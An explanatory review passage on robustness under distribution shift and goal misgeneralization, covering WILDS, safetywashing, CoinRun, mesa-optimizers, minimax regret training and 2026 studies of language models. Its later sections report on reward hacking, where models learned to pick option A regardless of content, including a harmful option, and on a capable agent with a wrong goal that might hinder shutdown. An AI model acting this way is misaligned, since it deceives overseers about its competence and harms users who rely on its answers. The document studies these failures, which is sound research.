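An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and ten times the storage, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit. They also tested whether ensembles did better only because they were bigger. Doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and large shifts. Minderer and colleagues later found that larger networks were better calibrated under shift, but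 they compared a much wider range of sizes.

MNIST was an exception, where SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but was clearly the best under large shifts, because it was less confident overall and less often confidently wrong. SVI was hard to train on larger datasets and performed very badly on the advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues warned that the ranking of methods on MNIST did not predict their ranking elsewhere, which weakens any claim about calibration based on small digit images.

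Even the ensembles were often confidently wrong on inputs from unknown classes. In a test on DNA sequences, classifiers trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others, for which every possible answer was wrong. With the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Shifts from real deployments

Artificial corruptions are easy to control, but robustness to them need not carry over to the changes that a deployed system meets. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, therefore assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises from actual use, such as a change of hospital, camera, country or user. Each example belongs to a domain d, such as one hospital, with its own distribution P_d. The training distribution is a mixture of domains:

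P_train = Σ q_d · P_d

where q_d is the share of domain d. The test distribution mixes domains in different shares. In domain generalization, the test domains do not occur in training at all, and the aim is usually a low average error on them. In subpopulation shift, every test domain does occur in training, but perhaps rarely, and the aim is a low error on the worst one. Some of the datasets combine the two.

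One of the domain generalization tasks is to detect tumors in small images of lymph node tissue. A network trained on slides from some hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the same hospitals, but only 70.3% of images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that slides from different hospitals differ mainly in how the tissue is stained.

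The task with subpopulation shift is to recognize toxic online comments. Classifiers can learn to associate the mention of a demographic group with toxicity, so Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy in the worst of these groups was 56.0%.

### Measuring the gap fairly

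The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% may not be entirely due to the shift. The two figures come from different images, and the new hospital's slides might be harder for any model, including one trained there. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart.

A fair comparison uses the same test data and changes only the training data. Ideally, one model would be trained on the old domains and another on the new ones, but the new domains rarely have enough labeled examples. Koh and colleagues instead trained the second model on a mixture of old and new where they could. On wheat from countries outside the original training data, the ordinary model scored 49.6% and the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3%, so about 14 points of the loss are due to the shift.

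The same method shows that the shift accounts for only part of the errors in a task where a network identifies land use in satellite images. A network trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward was right only 32.3% of the time in the region where it did worst. A network whose training included some of the later images reached only 48.6% there, so it got more than half of the region's images wrong even without the shift.

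Koh and colleagues had no such control in their main results for the tumor and comment data. The tumor results compare different hospitals, and the comment results compare the average with the worst group. Both show where the models fail, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the failure the shift caused.

Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly by race and location, but the difference turned out not to come from shift. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, and the researchers suspected that biased policing had made the records for those groups noisier.

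WILDS excludes this dataset and others where the shift reduced performance only slightly, such as several splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews by time or product category. Because the benchmark consists of shifts known to reduce performance, a developer cannot use its results to estimate how often a change of setting will do so.

### Training methods that target shift

Koh and colleagues also tested three training methods that use the domain labels. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data for four of the ten datasets.

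| | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors, new hospital | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Land use, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Code completion, new projects | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Comment toxicity, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

The methods rarely beat ordinary training and sometimes did much worse. The tumor results varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the small difference there between ordinary training and Group DRO is weak evidence that either is better.

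The comment data were the exception. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%. CORAL and IRM also improved worst-group accuracy, but Koh and colleagues attributed this to their implementation, which trained the network on more examples from the rare groups. It makes sense that these methods helped most under subpopulation shift, where the training data contain examples of the group with low accuracy. There are no such examples for a new hospital, so a method has to use the differences among the old hospitals to predict which differences will matter at the new one.

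### Larger models and broader training data

The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, and most were trained on one dataset. Pretraining on very large datasets changed the results on some tests. In 2021, Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, and reported that it lost much less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on several sets of naturally shifted photographs.

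Results for models such as CLIP are harder to interpret than the earlier ones. CLIP's training data, a large sample of the web, probably contains many foggy, blurred and badly compressed pictures, so the same test images may be a smaller shift for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet. This exposure is an advantage in use, but it doesn't show that CLIP would cope better with something missing from its own training data. Training on web data also makes the rule against training on the test corruptions hard to enforce.

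Calibration has not improved as steadily. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared language models on ordinary test questions and found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in their base models. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues later found that instruction tuning damages calibration. Neither result measures the effect of shift, but both concern the confidence a user would rely on when a shift occurs.

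### Robustness or general capability

If larger models do better on robustness tests anyway, a higher score may reflect only general progress. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such progress as an advance in safety. To find out which safety benchmarks are open to this, they gave each language model a capability score that combined its results on 12 general benchmarks, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on both. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

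Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, had a correlation of 97.9% with ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues concluded that the benchmark may once have measured something separate but now mostly measures overall performance. Resistance to an attacker's small changes to the pixels had a correlation of −41.8%, so it did not improve with general progress.

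For calibration, the answer depended on the measure. The correlation with accuracy was over 95% for the Brier score, but only 15% for images and 20% for language when they used a calibration error closely related to ECE. The Brier score of a model's chosen answers splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy means the share of right answers at each level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second has a much better Brier score only because it is more accurate. The Brier score is still useful for comparing corrections to a single model, as in the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues.

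Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scale will not solve. But a high rank correlation does not show that scale is closing the gap. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on clean images, and 20%, 30% and 40% on shifted ones. The rank correlation is 100%, yet every model loses 40 points. The relative measure of Hendrycks and Dietterich would show this loss. Ren and colleagues regret that later robustness research, such as the CLIP paper, moved away from measures that control for capability.

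Developers also get little guidance on how to use such measures. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 papers that measured properties such as robustness and fairness as well as performance on the main task. Of these, 62 also tried to improve the measure, but 59 of the 74 made no recommendation about its role in development. A developer may improve the score while weakening the property it is meant to measure, for example by training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

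One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post in which the same team presented its results, objected in the comments that the correlations describe how developers happened to build past models. Newer models are more capable and have also received more safety work, which could produce a correlation even if capability contributes nothing. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causation and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point. In the conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues also state that the results depend on the choice of models and benchmarks.

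Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that the correlation between a safety score and general capability can depend heavily on which models are tested and which measure is used. They studied a benchmark on which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether the behavior was unsafe. The share of safe records that models judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 among 20. Among the same 20 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The benchmark does not involve distribution shift, but the result is a reason for caution about concluding from a few models and a single score that robustness is or is not just capability.

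## Alignment under shift and goal misgeneralization

Safety researchers have disagreed about whether work on distribution shift does much to reduce the largest risks from AI.

### The dispute over relevance

In the 2020 post *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He gave out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10, and interpretability and accountability 8 each. He called the scores entirely subjective. His reading list for out-of-distribution robustness included Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector and ODIN, so the low score covers detection as well as accuracy.

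Critch thought that progress on robustness would mostly help companies deploy more AI sooner. He also thought that researchers in the area seldom reflect on how society works, and so fail to see the consequences of what they help build. Since companies need reliable products, he expected them to pay for the research anyway. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 1 by 2030.

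A commenter replied that the claim about deployment depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If a company releases it as soon as it is 99% reliable, better methods bring the release forward but the product is still 99% reliable. If the company weighs reliability against speed and other qualities, users get some of the improvement. Neither side offered data, but Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that companies behave roughly as in the first case.

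The same commenter also questioned how Critch had drawn the boundaries of the field. Developers can test a system for a property such as honesty only before release, and they need to know whether the property will last. The commenter regarded this as basically the goal of robustness research, and added that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would have recognized as bad if it had appeared in training.

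Dan Hendrycks and a co-author argued for detection and calibration in 2022, in the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wrote that a good anomaly detector could expose an AI system already doing harm on a small scale and could trigger a cautious fallback. They compared calibration to the dials in a chemical plant, which operators learn to ignore if the readings are unreliable. They also raised the objections that a detector doesn't change what a system is trying to do and that a warning is useless if nobody can stop the system any more.

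### Robust capabilities and robust goals

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) argued that more robustness can be worse than less. The post grew out of work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Mikulik and three others about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Developers select such a model because it does well on the objective they train it for, called the base objective. The model's own objective, called its mesa-objective, may differ.

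In a new situation, a mesa-optimizer can break down, or it can remain competent but achieve something other than the base objective. Both failures lower its score on the base objective, so a single measure of robustness does not distinguish them. Mikulik proposed splitting robustness into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", but acknowledged that neither had an obvious measure. A system that breaks down usually does limited damage, while a capable one with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down. For some systems, breaking down would therefore be the preferable failure.

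The argument does not depend on mesa-optimizers. In general form, it runs as follows:

1. Two different goals can earn the same reward in every training situation.
2. Training may then produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal.
3. The agent's competence may survive a shift that makes the two goals come apart.
4. If it does, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

This shows only that the failure is possible. How often it happens depends on which goals training tends to produce, and finding that out requires experiments.

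The distinction can also be hard to draw from behavior alone. An agent that walks past a coin and stops at a wall may be a good planner that wants to reach the wall, or a poor planner that wants the coin and expects to find it there. In the discussion of Mikulik's post, one reader doubted that two axes were any better than one if behavior does not divide uniquely into a goal and a level of competence. Another replied that the division is impossible only without further assumptions, and that people normally have further information. They can often tell whether a colleague is unable or unwilling to do a job. Researchers can also retrain or prompt a model to check whether it has a skill it seems to lack.

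That reply holds to the extent that such tests are available. Another commenter suggested a test that involves inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new setting, then counting how many training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward function.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a formal definition and the first experimental demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Their definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent saw and did:

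p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible fixed rules of behavior d

Here η is the weight each possibility gets before anyone observes the behavior. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In other words, the agent fails at its task, but its behavior is better explained by pursuit of some goal than by a rule without a goal.

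In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues could calculate the probability that a policy was goal-directed. It was over 99.9% for a policy that reliably went to the place where its target had been during training, and about 7% for one that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out in richer environments, so in their video games the researchers inferred the goal from behavior.

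The best known of these games is CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The levels vary, but in training the coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random. The agent still crossed the levels skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

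Counting collected coins understates goal misgeneralization because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and a normally trained agent only 3.63 percentage points more often. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and rarer still as that share grew. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. A developer who hasn't considered that the agent might learn to head for the wall has no reason to move the coin away from it.

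"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports similar failures in other games. An agent controlling a mouse was trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color over shape. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, since the training reward fitted seeking yellow objects and seeking lines equally well.

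In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Collecting keys and opening chests were different goals even in training, but collecting keys was close enough to the real task and gave the agent something to aim at more often.

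The researchers also ran an experiment that bears on the objection about goals and competence. The CoinRun agent might have been seeking the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, which look the same in normal levels. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. A separate part of the system, the critic, forecasts future reward during training. Its forecasts were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin: moving right for the agent and reaching the wall for the critic. The experiment cannot prove that only one goal fits the agent's behavior, but it rules out seeking the wall, which observing the agent in normal levels could not do.

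### Correct feedback and an unintended goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues introduced the name "goal misgeneralization" in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) for what Langosco and colleagues had earlier called "objective robustness failure". They extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the model must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief retraining, would make it do the task well. Their definition, which they describe as provisional, therefore includes the reply to the objection. It does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

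One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for the value of each unknown before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It could evidently do the arithmetic, and its behavior was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

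A more harmful case arose in a system other researchers had built for a different purpose. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it broke down and got stuck, which was less harmful than following the wrong order.

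In all these cases, the training reward was correct. A system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in the new setting on the same reward it was trained with, whereas a system trained on a flawed reward scores well while doing something undesirable. Correcting the reward function would therefore not help, because the training situations did not distinguish the intended goal from the one the system learned.

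Goal misgeneralization is not always easy to distinguish from the effects of flawed training feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. Training may have included few harmful questions, so that the goal of giving an informative answer fitted nearly all the feedback. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, and some may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

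### Whether a detector would catch the failure

CoinRun's training levels never have a coin in the middle, so levels that do should contain a difference that an out-of-distribution detector can pick up. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether detection helps in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent could ask for help at any step, and a second agent, trained on the new levels, would then choose the action. In one method, the agent asked for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, much like the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector for classifiers. Four other methods also used the agent's scores for its possible actions, and a separate anomaly detector took either the screen or the agent's internal features as input.

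All the methods did better than no help, but none did better than asking for help at random times, equally often. The methods based on action scores did clearly worse than random asking. They mostly asked at the far wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so the helper could often intervene in time.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen as input asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The one given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges. They inferred that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges was a good strategy. However, Li and colleagues later found a related limit in image classifiers,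 whose features can omit information that their training task did not require.

Trinh and colleagues did not test calibration, but it would probably help little. The probability of an action describes how consistently the agent chooses it, not how likely it is to serve the designer's goal. The critic's forecast of reward is closer to a confidence that could turn out right or wrong. But engineers would have to calibrate it on training levels, where the coin is always at the wall and a high forecast there is correct. The forecast would stay high in a new level with no coin at the wall.

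Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that fit the training data and asking a person when the models disagree, an idea close to the KWIK learner of 2008. An ensemble would catch the CoinRun failure only if some members had learned to seek the coin, because members that had all learned to run right would agree. If the system acts only when every member agrees, it may ask for help too often to be useful.

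### Training on the cases that matter

A different approach is to find the situations in which the goals come apart and train on more of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to do this without knowing the unintended goal in advance. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best achievable reward and what it gets:

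regret(policy, level) = best expected reward in the level − expected reward of the policy

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. In a hypothetical example, reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels but only 10% of levels after deployment. An agent that always goes to the corner gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere.

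| | Agent seeks the corner | Agent seeks the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average reward in use | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Highest regret in any level | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If training can stop within 0.02 of the best average reward, either agent is acceptable. An adversary would put the cheese away from the corner every time, making the corner-seeking agent unacceptable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved general versions of both results. Ordinary training can stop at a policy with the wrong goal if the proportion of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the tolerated shortfall in reward. A policy within that shortfall of the minimax optimum is also within it of the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels.

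Tests of the idea used three grid worlds with a mouse. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general rule. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best achievable reward, which is not normally available.

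One of the methods did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it used estimated regret. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were too low and misled the adversary. The approach also assumes that developers can generate levels in which the goals differ, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. A simulator can easily move cheese around a maze, but it is harder to produce every relevant situation for a system that works in the open world.

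### Links to other kinds of shift

The coin's usual place by the wall is a spurious correlation, a non-causal link in the training data that changes in deployment. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, tried to connect such causes of shift systematically to safety problems. They sorted shifts into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, and safety problems into security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy. For some pairs of a shift and a safety problem, a method for one helps with the other. For other pairs, they argue, the definitions are similar enough for methods to carry over in both directions.

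Liu and colleagues match covariate shift, which they call individual selection bias, with data pruning, which means choosing a small part of a dataset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole. In both cases, a model learns from one distribution of inputs and has to work on another. They classify pruning under democracy because cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced models. The mathematical parallel is useful for exchanging methods but only remotely relevant to safety, and alignment is not among their four categories.

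### Language models in 2026

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a deliberate attempt to produce a version of the CoinRun failure in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice math questions whose correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions whose answers were shuffled.

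Many smaller models had learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. After training on shuffled answers, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy, but size did not predict the result across model families. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 94% of the time.

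Some models still worked out the right answer and then selected A. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a judging model found this mismatch in 66% of responses, compared with 6% after training on shuffled answers. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found 19% and 0%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both measures indicate that the model had kept some of its ability to solve the problems.

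The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. In a prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but the difference shows that the model chose by position, not content.

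*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave much more widely. The training data for emergent misalignment often contain objectionable material, such as harmful advice. But Mishra and colleagues used only correct answers, so screening for bad examples would have removed nothing.

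Further training on shuffled answers brought some models back to normal on math. But two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects, which a developer who checked only math would have missed.
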